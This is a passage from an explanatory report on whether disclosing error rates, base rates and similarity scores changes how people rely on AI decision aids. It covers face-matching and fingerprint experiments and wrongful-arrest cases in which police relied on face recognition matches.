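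Whether an error rate should make reviewers rely on a tool more or less depends partly on their training. A person who knows nothing about skin lesions will make better decisions if a label persuades them to defer to a model that is right 80% of the time, but a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time would make worse decisions by deferring to it. Results from people who are less accurate than the tool therefore tend to make disclosure look useful when it increases reliance, and may mislead anyone choosing a label for experts.

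Cao and colleagues gave participants no feedback, while Yin and colleagues gave a single summary halfway through, after which the stated accuracy mattered much less. Officers rarely learn whether a match was correct, so an accurate label is more valuable to them and an inflated one more dangerous.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation could instead make reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's, so that they can't substitute its output for their own checking. Showing an error rate addresses how much weight reviewers give the output once they see it.

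Reviewers who decide before seeing the tool's answer can also use disagreement as a warning about a particular case, which a fixed error rate can't provide. Suppose a reviewer gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the tool gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they will agree on 74 questions, and the tool will be right on 97% of those. It will be right on only 69% of the 26 questions where they disagree. Rechecking those 26 would cover eight of the tool's ten errors.

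Whether the AI agrees with a reviewer's first answer is a weak clue to whether the AI is right when people and tools err on the same cases. In the skin cancer experiment, the AI was right in 83% of the cases where it agreed with the participant's first answer and in 77% of those where it disagreed. Of the 150 judgments on which the AI was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake in 64. They almost never changed an answer the AI agreed with, and their confidence in it rose by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. When both were wrong, deciding first and then seeing the AI agree made participants more confident in the mistake.

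Participants in that experiment all answered before seeing the AI's advice, yet they still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The dengue experiment used the same order, and people's first answers gradually took on the tool's skew. A reviewer who has used the same tool for a year may therefore not be deciding independently, even when its output is hidden.

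Some experiments compared answering before seeing the AI's suggestion with answering after. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested answering first as one of three ways to make people engage with a question. The 199 participants overrelied on the AI less with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. They also liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for an organisation whose reviewers are short of time. Cao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that delaying the advice or slowing people down reduces overreliance.

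Engel and Grgić-Hlača come closest to combining deciding first with disclosure. In their main design, participants judged each defendant before seeing the program's prediction, and in another version they saw it straight away. The court's warnings did not change bail decisions in either version, so they did not fail merely because participants had already committed to an answer. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to four groups that saw an error rate, decided first, did both or did neither. The direct evidence of reduced overreliance is stronger for deciding first than for disclosure, but it comes from a comparison with explanations. Nobody has shown how much more deciding first would reduce overreliance than an accurate error rate would, or how much it would add to one.

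## Experiments on face and fingerprint identification

People who review face recognition results do one of two jobs. In a one-to-one check, the software compares a traveller with the photograph in a passport, and an officer decides whether both show the same person. In a search, the software returns a list of candidate faces, and the reviewer decides which, if any, belongs to the person sought. Fingerprint examiners use similar software to search databases of prints.

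Most pairs of photographs in a one-to-one passport check match, because almost all travellers carry their own passports. In a police database search, most pairs don't match, because almost everyone in the database had nothing to do with the crime. Seeing an accurate base rate should therefore make a border officer more willing to accept a match and a detective less willing to.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) cites the limits that Frontex, the European border agency, sets for automatic passport gates. A gate must accept fewer than 0.1% of people whose faces don't match their passports and reject fewer than 5% of those whose faces do. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 uses someone else's passport. Among those 10,000, a gate that only just met both limits would almost certainly reject the impostor,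 but it would also reject about 500 honest travellers. An officer who knew this would expect about one rejection in 500 to be right and practically every acceptance to be right. These accurate figures would give the officer a reason to check both rejections and acceptances less carefully.

Officers are also worse at comparing faces than most people assume. Carragher and Hancock report that people commonly misjudge 10 to 20% of pairs of unfamiliar faces when the photographs are good, and more than 30% when the photographs vary as they do in practice. One group of passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' scores ranged from 57 to 95% correct. The best software now outperforms nearly everyone on such tests, so an accurate figure for its error rate will often give a reviewer a reason to defer to the software.

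### Labels that say "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a system's answer affects people in one-to-one checks. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 who got easy pairs of celebrities wrong. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of this second group and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

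| Label | Different people called the same | Same person recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

The labels shifted volunteers' response bias, but differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because worthless labels pushed volunteers towards the right answer about as often as away from it. Human and computer labels influenced volunteers equally, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%).

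In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann found that a system's answers similarly swayed people's decisions, using labels that were right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. They suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues argue that inattention would have lowered sensitivity, so the labels must act later, when people decide how much resemblance is enough to call a match.

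If they are right, telling volunteers how accurate the labels were could reduce errors of this kind. Volunteers who knew that the labels were right half the time would have had no reason to lower their standard for a "same" label. But Howard and colleagues did not tell any of the volunteers how accurate the labels were.

### An exact figure compared with a vague assurance

Carragher and Hancock came closer to testing disclosure. In five online experiments, adults in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 after seeing a simulated system's answer. Half of the pairs showed the same person. A real research system had classified all the pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors, in most of the experiments by reversing its answers on the pairs whose scores were closest to its match threshold. Control groups judged the second 84 pairs without help and did not improve.

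In two of the experiments, some participants worked with a system that was right on 92.9% of pairs and others with one that was right on 54.8%. In the first of these, the researchers told participants exactly how accurate their system was. In the second, they said only that it would be right on "most" trials, which was true of both systems.

| System's accuracy | What participants heard | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
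|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | The exact figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Right on "most" trials | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | The exact figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Right on "most" trials | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Carragher and Hancock predicted that people who didn't know the system's exact accuracy would follow the good system too little and the poor one too much. But telling participants the exact figure made no significant difference to their own accuracy or sensitivity. Forgetting doesn't explain this result, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't afterwards pick the stated figure from two options.

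This is some of the most relevant evidence on disclosure for face recognition, but it has limits. The researchers compared two separate experiments, each with about 50 people per group, so they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. They also compared an exact figure with a vague assurance, whereas an organisation may be choosing between giving a figure and saying nothing. Finally, they measured participants' accuracy, which doesn't directly show how often participants followed the system.

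The formula for people who can't tell good advice from bad roughly estimates that participants with the good system adopted its answer in about 45% of disagreements when they knew the exact figure and about 37% when they didn't. If this difference is real, knowing the figure made people rely on the system slightly more. They would still have done much better by accepting every answer.

People who knew only that a system was right on "most" trials avoided being misled by one that was right 55% of the time. Carragher and Hancock suggest that they noticed it making mistakes on easy pairs. They could also have noticed how often they disagreed with it. If a person's errors are unrelated to the system's, someone who gets 76% right will disagree with the good system on about 23 of 84 pairs and with the poor one on about 40. A reviewer of one-to-one checks can use this clue without learning any correct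 answers, but it would be much weaker for two systems that were right 99% and 99.9% of the time.

In another of the experiments, participants knew that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, but they still overruled many of its right answers, and their accuracy rose only from 75% to 83%. They also accepted wrong answers. Where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on pairs that matched and 15 on pairs that didn't, although only four pairs in the set had wrong answers.

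A similarity score beside each answer did not help significantly. The scores ran from 0 to 1, with a match declared at 0.5, and the two wrong answers in each set had scores of 0.45 and 0.55. No right answer had a score that close to 0.5. Someone who followed the system except on those two pairs would have got everything right, while participants averaged 87%. Most of their errors must have come from overruling the system on pairs with clearer scores.

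In the last experiment, all participants knew that the system was right on 90.5% of pairs. For one group, the system was wrong on the easiest pairs, which at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. For another, it was wrong on the hardest pairs. Carragher and Hancock expected the first group to catch the obvious mistakes and do better than the system. But both groups got 83% right, and accuracy on the easy pairs still fell when the system's answer was wrong. Knowing the error rate therefore didn't stop people from accepting errors that most of them could have caught.

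### When impostors are rare

Few of the face pairs checked at a real border are mismatches. Papesh and Goldinger showed in 2014 that people miss about a quarter of mismatches when mismatches make up 50% of pairs, and nearly half when they make up only 10%. Later researchers found the same effect in professionals.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether software helps under these conditions. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 were mismatches. They told participants that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair on their own and then again with the system's output. The system gave 54 of them a similarity score and the other 56 only "match" or "mismatch".

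The system's answers were right on every pair, but no participant scored 100%. Seeing only the label and seeing the score improved sensitivity by about the same amount. Participants who saw only the label were more inclined to say "match", so they missed more impostors. They also changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the system's score was extreme or close to the threshold. Those who saw the score changed their minds less when it was close to the threshold.

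People also came to lean towards "match" in the answers they gave before seeing the system's output. In the group that saw only labels, this lean appeared within the first 40 pairs. People's first answers shifted similarly in the dengue experiment, where the model was trained on skewed data.

It is less clear that the labels caused people to lean towards "match". Mueller and colleagues also tested 111 people who had no system, and they leaned towards "match" about as much as the people who saw labels and more than those who saw scores. The frequent matches may have produced the leaning, and the scores may have partly counteracted it. The comparison is also across three consecutive experiments, so the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random.

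Every participant was told the base rate, so the experiment can't show what effect this had. In signal detection theory, someone who knows that 90% of pairs match and wants only to avoid errors should need less resemblance before saying "match". A person who said "match" to every pair would have scored 90% and let all 16 impostors through. Accepting less resemblance is no longer sensible once missing an impostor is at least nine times as bad as stopping an honest traveller. A border agency that tells its officers the base rate without saying how much worse a miss is could therefore make them less likely to catch impostors.

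The system made no mistakes, so participants were wrong whenever they departed from its advice. The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about how people use a near-perfect system, but it did not test whether they would catch its mistakes.

### Searches, long lists and close lookalikes

Searches are harder for people than one-to-one checks. In 2015 White, Dunn and colleagues used commercial software to list the eight faces in a database of millions that most resembled a photograph. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants picked the right person on 45% of the lists that contained him, and correctly picked nobody on 45% of the lists that did not. Passport staff who used such software daily also made errors on more than half of the lists. Professional facial examiners do better. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated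 Facial Recognition Searches*, put their error rates at around 30% on simulated searches.

At these rates, the share of picks that are right depends heavily on how often the list contains the right person. If half of the lists do, reviewers like White's participants will pick the right person in about 22 of 100 searches and an innocent one in at least 27, so at most 45% of their picks will be right. If only one list in ten contains the right person, at most 8% will be. A reviewer who looks only at the photographs can't know how often the lists contain the right person.

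Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested novices and professional reviewers with lists of faces that varied in length. Carragher and Hancock report that both groups made more errors on longer lists. Each added face gives the reviewer another comparison to make and another chance to pick the wrong person.

Heyer and colleagues provide evidence for shorter lists, but their result doesn't show how reviewers cope when a larger pool fills the list with people who look more like the suspect. Making the list longer instead adds people who look less like him.

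Fingerprint examiners use the term "close non-matches" for prints from different people that look extremely similar. Stewart and Kukucka write that these prints increase the risk of false identification, citing Koehler and Liu's *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (2021). *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes the best-known example, in which American examiners wrongly linked a man to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. A computer search of tens of millions of prints had found his, which was remarkably similar to the one from the scene.

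Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners have to set a higher standard for calling two prints a match when a computer has picked one of them from millions, which bears directly on telling reviewers the pool size. Examiners learn from experience how much similarity is enough. If that experience comes from comparing crime-scene prints with those of suspects whom detectives found by other means, their standard will be too low for a print found by computer search. At present they have to judge by intuition how far to raise it.

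None of the experiments described here compared reviewers who knew the size of the pool with reviewers who did not. A good test would use candidate lists from a pool of 10,000 and a pool of ten million, and for each pool, one group of reviewers would be told the size and another would not. Dror and Wertheim's argument implies that reviewers told "ten million" would demand a closer resemblance, and that those told "10,000" would change less. A third group could instead be told what the size implies, such as how often the top candidate from a pool that large is the right person. Research on base-rate neglect suggests that this would work better than giving the size alone.

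### Prints at the top of the list

The strongest evidence about professionals comes from fingerprint identification. Dror and Wertheim gave 23 working examiners, all qualified to testify in court, 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality as part of their normal casework, without telling them they were in a study. Each print came with a list of ten or twenty candidates from an automated fingerprint system. The researchers put the matching print at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out. Most lists had no match, as in real casework. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which came to 2,400 comparisons each.

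*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports that a print's position in the list affected examiners' conclusions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. Wrong identifications were more likely at the top of the list, and examiners made some of them even though the correct print was further down. Raising or lowering the system's similarity scores did not affect their decisions on the matching prints. Stewart and Kukucka add that the examiners spent longer on whichever print came first.

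In ordinary work, examiners have some reason to favor the top print, because the software puts the most similar print there and it is more likely to be the match. The researchers shuffled the lists, and the examiners had no way of knowing. The experiment therefore can't show that examiners make more errors with properly ranked lists than with shuffled ones. It does show that the ranking influences their conclusions about the prints themselves, and can lead an experienced examiner to stop at the wrong print.

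The researchers' pool was also small, at just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints. A national database would supply much closer non-matches, and Dror and Wertheim note that irrelevant information has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. So the effect of position could be larger with a national database.

Showing examiners an overall error rate would not obviously help with this problem. An examiner who knows that the system's first candidate is wrong in 70% of searches has reason to check it carefully, but may still spend less time on the fifteenth.

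### Random scores on three wrong faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether confidence scores have a similar effect on face searches. They recruited 149 American adults online, without selecting for experience in comparing faces. Each participant saw a surveillance photograph of a robber and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates were presumably innocent people whose photographs the researchers had found online. The researchers randomly assigned the three faces "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and then chose one of the candidates or "none of them".

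| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 participants who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar participants said the faces looked, but had no detectable effect on which man they accused. The 110 participants who chose someone (74% of the sample) split almost evenly among the three candidates.

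Each participant also did a second search, which showed biographical details instead of scores. One candidate, picked at random, was said to have committed similar crimes, another to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and a third to have served in the Coast Guard. In this search, 57% of participants chose someone. Of those, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, and the other two received 26% and 23%.

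Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both automation bias and irrelevant background details interfered with the search. The choices support this for background details, but the evidence for automation bias is limited to the ratings. Dror and Wertheim explain how the two measures can differ. A bias may favor one side without being strong enough to change the person's choice.

Other explanations are possible. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. The faces in the first search were White and those in the second were Black. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest that a story may influence people more than a number. Many participants may not have taken in either, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when sorting six statements about the candidates into true and false.

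The most worrying result is that 74% accused an innocent man. We can't tell how much the scores contributed, because every participant saw three high scores in that search and there was no comparison group with low scores or none. Someone who read 84 as "84% likely" would have had good reason to think that the robber was on the list. But the scores can't have been the chances that each man was the robber, because at most one of the three could be, and 98%, 90% and 84% add up to 272%. A program that shows such scores without explaining them encourages this mistake.

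No group in the experiment learned how often the program was wrong or how many faces it had searched. The most useful figure would have been how often such a list contains the culprit. Stewart and Kukucka recommend making a similar point in words, by reminding people who review candidate lists that the culprit may not be on them. Research on eyewitness line-ups has led psychologists to advise giving witnesses the same reminder beforehand.

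They also suggest adding faces of people who can't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had died before it. A reviewer who picks one of these faces has certainly made an error. Suppose they make up half of each list and look as much like the suspect as the other faces do. If reviewers pick one in 10 of every 100 searches, they are probably picking innocent people from the other half about as often. An organisation could use this method to measure how often its own reviewers make errors with its database and photographs, and then tell them the rate.

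### Whether to hide the scores or explain them

Researchers disagree about what reviewers should see. For fingerprint searches, Gibb and Riemen (2023) propose "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison". Dror and Kukucka (2021) propose a more general procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, which keeps irrelevant information from examiners and minimises, delays and documents relevant information that could bias them.

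Stewart and Kukucka apply both ideas to face recognition. The cautious option is to hide the scores, remove biographical details and put the candidates in random order. The alternative is to reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and let the reviewer revise it if the change is also recorded. In either case, a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer should check the result.

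By contrast, Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score. Without it, a reviewer has to treat a match that barely passed the threshold the same as one that passed easily. People in Mueller's experiment who saw scores treated the two differently.

The main argument for hiding scores is that it keeps the reviewer's judgment independent of the software's. Suppose the software's match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by 10, and a reviewer's independent judgment does the same. Together they multiply the odds by 100. If the reviewer agreed only because of the score, the two together multiply the odds by only 10. A detective or jury who hears that the reviewer "confirmed" the match will then count the same evidence twice.

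Hiding the score doesn't make the reviewer fully independent, though, because the software still selects which faces to show. Pairs that are difficult for the software also tend to be difficult for people, so a reviewer who has never seen the score can still share some of the software's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock measured a correlation of .56 between the system's scores and human accuracy on matching pairs, and a weaker one of −.27 on mismatches.

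Reviewers who see the score only after giving their own answer may still abandon that answer when it is right, as people in the skin cancer experiment often did when the AI disagreed. But if the first answer is recorded, a supervisor or a court can see that the reviewer changed it, and in which direction.

The experiments so far give limited support to either showing or hiding scores. Dror and Wertheim's examiners were influenced by position in the list but not by scores, which supports shuffling lists more than hiding scores. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, scores influenced participants' ratings but not their choices. Mueller and colleagues found that showing scores reduced a bias towards "match" without improving sensitivity, and Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit. Both of these teams compared people who saw scores with people who saw only labels, but neither compared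 showing a score from the start with revealing it after a first decision. Mueller's participants always judged a pair before they saw the system's output for it, while Carragher and Hancock's saw the output before they answered.

The two sides are also discussing different kinds of scores. Stewart and Kukucka tested random scores, so relying on them could only make a reviewer less accurate. Mueller and colleagues used real scores, and every match scored higher than every mismatch. Neither kind is a calibrated probability. The threshold for a match is a raw score of 0.3 in the research system behind Mueller's experiment and 0.4 in Carragher and Hancock's. Mueller and colleagues rescaled their scores to put the threshold at 0.5, because they thought people would find that easier to understand. On either raw scale, a score of 0.45 counts as a match, although many reviewers would consider it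 doubtful.

A calibrated display would convert the score into a frequency for the search at hand. It might show that the top candidate was the right person in 30 of 100 past searches with a pool of this size and a top score in this range. An organisation could produce this figure only if it knew the outcomes of enough past searches, and it would have to recalculate the figure as the database grew.

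Another approach, which researchers call fusion, takes the weighing of the score away from the reviewer. A person and a system judge the same pair separately and a formula averages their answers, so the score counts towards the result without the reviewer seeing it. Carragher and Hancock cite work by Phillips and colleagues (2018) in which this was more accurate than either alone. Reviewers would still need a way to flag an absurd match, such as one between people of different sexes, because an average could let it through.

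To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly assign professional reviewers to shuffled lists without scores, scores revealed after a first decision, raw scores from the start, or calibrated frequencies with the pool size. The lists should come from a large database and a system that makes its own mistakes, and many should not contain the right person. Researchers should count right candidates rejected as well as wrong ones accepted. If hiding the scores reduced false identifications and lost few correct ones, Gibb and Riemen would have the better case. If reviewers with calibrated frequencies made no more false identifications than those without scores, and found more of the right people, the frequencies should stay on the screen. Dror and Wertheim showed that such a test can run inside ordinary casework, where examiners don't know which lists have a known answer.

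## Evidence from tools in use

As of March 2026, at least nine people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a mistaken face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen that June, and lawyers for one of those arrested counted 15 in July. Some of the added cases were old arrests that had only just become public. For example, Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case didn't reach the news until April 2026.

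Court files from these cases show how working investigators treated a match, and what anyone had told them about the software's limits.

### A warning printed on the search report

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face search in March 2019 and sent back one name, Robert Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams, who had been driving home from work during the theft, and held him for about 30 hours.

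Krystal Howard, who manages the state police's face recognition unit, explained the search in *The videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She estimated that the database held 50 million photographs. Each of two algorithms returned the 243 faces it rated most similar. Williams was on the newer algorithm's list but not the older one's. The unit had used the older algorithm since about 2001 without paying for updates.

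Examiners in the unit go through such lists and compare likely faces with the suspect's, feature by feature. They can stop when they find one they think is right. Colleagues must agree before the unit sends out the lead. They receive only the chosen face, and Howard guessed that they look back at the full search about half the time. The unit trains examiners to ignore the similarity scores, but the scores stay visible under the photographs. The photographs are also sorted by score, so an examiner who ignores the numbers still knows which face the software rated highest.

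The detective in Detroit saw much less. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, the report he received left out the software's score and the other candidates. It carried a warning in capital letters that the document was "not a positive identification" and "not probable cause to arrest", and that police needed to investigate further. The words "investigative lead only" appeared in red.

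A warning like this is an instruction and contains neither an error rate nor a base rate. The report would carry the same words whether 95 of every 100 leads were right or only five. The detective could learn from the warning that he needed more evidence, but not how doubtful the lead was or how much evidence would be enough.

The detective did look for more evidence. The ACLU alleges that he tried and failed to show photographs to the store's employees, one of whom had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. He then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the store. She already knew about the face recognition match, and she picked Williams after comparing the photographs with a still from the same video. That day the detective wrote a warrant request that called the software's result a "hit" and omitted the warning.

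The contractor had repeated the software's comparison using the same footage, so her answer added little. Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time, information the software did not have. No court ruled on these allegations because the case was settled, but James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, called the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

The details that the report omitted were also evidence. If the older algorithm had a 50% chance of listing the real thief and a 10% chance of listing an innocent lookalike, Williams's absence from its list would have cut the odds that he was the thief by nearly half (0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56). Williams also had a more recent licence photograph on file, which the ACLU says did not come up as a likely match.

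An error rate would have been harder to provide. Howard testified that her unit now asks police departments whether its leads proved right, but often gets no reply. She thought this practice began after 2019, and she did not know what share of the leads had been right. Craig has said that the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used it by itself, which amounts to a predictive value of 4%. However, the complaint cites no data for this figure, which applies to the software alone, not to the leads that remain after examiners have rejected most of the candidates.

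### A match of 93%

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to get a girl under 12 to leave with him. A sergeant in the county sheriff's office ran a face search for the local police. The investigating officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. This account comes mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side of an ongoing lawsuit.

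The ACLU believes that the sergeant's email contained no caution and did not give the number of candidates or their scores. Both agencies had expressed the usual caution elsewhere. The officer's department had a written order that called face search results "strictly investigative leads". According to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI*, the sheriff had said that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The warrant application included the 93% figure but not the caution.

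The "93% match" was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, though most people would read it that way. The sheriff's office had access to a Florida database of more than 38.5 million images, though the complaint does not establish that the sergeant used it. Suppose he did, that each image showed a different person, and that one stranger in a million would score 93% or more against a picture this poor. About 38 strangers would then reach that score. Even if the culprit was also in the database and scored as high, each of these people would have only about a one in 40 chance of being him.

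By the ACLU's account, the officer had several reasons to doubt the match, or could easily have found them:

- The restaurant's manager described the man as a regular customer.
- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon told the officer by telephone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
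- The man had apparently ordered his food in advance, so the restaurant may have had his account details, but police did not ask for them.

The warrant application mentioned none of this. In August 2024, a judge signed the warrant and deputies arrested Dillon. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed he had been at work on the day in question, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

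If these allegations are true, the officer asked for the licence plate search himself and then went ahead despite its result, rather than simply failing to look. That would be the strong kind of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, which an accurate figure is most likely to correct.

But the officer may have been relying on his own comparison of the images. Dillon recalls him saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced. To doubt that impression, he would have needed to know that searching a large database tends to turn up innocent lookalikes.

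### Why a witness may add little

In both cases the police treated a photo line-up as confirmation. The ACLU says that in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. The restaurant manager who picked Dillon wrote that she was "100%" sure.

According to the ACLU, the software picks a candidate who looks like the culprit, while police pick the other photographs to look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the set.

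A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when face recognition software found the suspect. As an invented example, suppose a witness who sees six photographs picks the real culprit 80% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a tip, and he looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, the witness will pick him at most about 17% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by nearly five. If the software found him because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and being picked would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

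A detective told that only 5% of leads are right could therefore still misjudge a lead. An ordinary identification would raise the probability from 5% to about 20%, and this weaker one would raise it to about 7%. Neither probability comes close to justifying an arrest, but a detective who doesn't do the calculation may feel that a second source has confirmed the lead.

### Cautions in other cases

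Three other lawsuits show what written cautions were in force. They are reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) and two Biometric Update articles, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* and *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

| Person arrested | Written caution, according to the source | Evidence against the match |
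|---|---|---|
| Alain Vizcay Osorio (Florence, Kentucky, 2024) | Department policy that matches are only leads | He was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque |
| Angela Lipps (for police in Fargo, North Dakota, 2025) | Vendors' disclaimers, and policies of the state and a neighbouring force | She lived about 1,200 miles away, and no records placed her in North Dakota |
| Jason Killinger (Reno, Nevada, 2023) | None, as the department had no policy | He was carrying several identity documents in his own name |

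Killinger was leaving a casino when its face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. The software reportedly rated the match 100% certain. The responding officer had Killinger's driving licence, which showed his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer told his supervisor he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the motor vehicles department, and arrested him.

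If the officer takes a match as certain, no document can count against it, and a genuine-looking licence must be fraudulent. Suppose instead that the officer believes the match is 95% likely to be right, which is odds of 19 to 1. If a different man is a thousand times as likely as the banned one to carry such a licence, seeing it lowers the odds to 19 to 1,000, or a chance of about 2%. When an error rate is stated honestly, even a low one, a reviewer's own evidence can outweigh the match.

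The officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none. We can't tell whether being told this beforehand would have changed what he did, since the officers in Florence and Fargo allegedly went ahead despite written policies requiring corroboration.

### What reviewers learn in training

A policy or a figure can only affect people who know about it and understand it. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers seven law enforcement agencies. All seven began using commercial or nonprofit face search services without requiring staff training. The six with data ran about 60,000 searches in total before requiring training. At the FBI, ten of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed training. The services search billions of photographs, so the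 effect of pool size is about as large as it can be.

A GAO audit shows that many federal users could have run face recognition searches without training. The training would have covered how the technology works, which photographs are suitable and how to interpret the results, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The GAO did not measure how many searches led to errors or whether trained staff made fewer.

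The agencies have since acted on much of this. The FBI introduced a training requirement in December 2023. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a course for staff who plan to use such tools.

In Michigan, the training did not reach the detective who made the decision. Howard's examiners take two outside courses on comparing faces. Her unit also trained analysts in the Detroit police's intelligence bureau, but not detectives, and the ACLU alleges that the detective in Williams's case never learned how face recognition works. The people who understood the list of 243 candidates passed one name to a detective who did not, and he passed a "hit" to a prosecutor and a magistrate, who knew even less. A figure on the search report could have affected the warrant only if it had been passed on at each step.

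### Errors that reviewers catch

Wrongful arrests become public only when every reviewer has missed the error. If an examiner rejects all 243 candidates, or a detective clears a man with one telephone call, there is no lawsuit. Two departments could each receive 1,000 leads and make one wrongful arrest, with 900 wrong leads in the first and 100 in the second. Detectives would have caught 899 of 900 errors in the first department and 99 of 100 in the second, but the court records would look the same.

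The known cases also leave out some of the errors that got through. Jameson Spivack, a researcher at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, told NPR in a broadcast carried by WFAE (2020) that most people arrested through face recognition never learn that police used it. Conversely, some arrests blamed on face recognition may not have involved it. In a case described in FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*, the police say they found the woman through a partial licence plate and did not use face recognition.

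Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 known wrongful arrests either. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but dividing 15 by that number would assume that every wrongful arrest had come to light.

Risk scores are easier to study in the field because an agency can keep a record of every case, including those that went well. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A program scored each report for risk, and staff decided whether to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

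These staff could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, which many laboratory participants could not. They had the caller's account as well as the score, so they could check the score against it. A detective comparing two similar faces has no other evidence unless he goes and finds it. The study did not test whether disclosing an error rate would have helped staff catch more wrong scores.

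The arrests can't show whether a caution reduces reliance on matches either. Investigators who relied on a match despite a caution might have done so more often without one, and nobody has compared the two. A central unit such as Michigan's could run the comparison with little extra work. It could choose half of its reports at random and print on them the share of past leads that proved right. It could then compare how often detectives in each group found independent evidence before seeking a warrant, and how many wrong and right leads they dropped.

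### What the law requires

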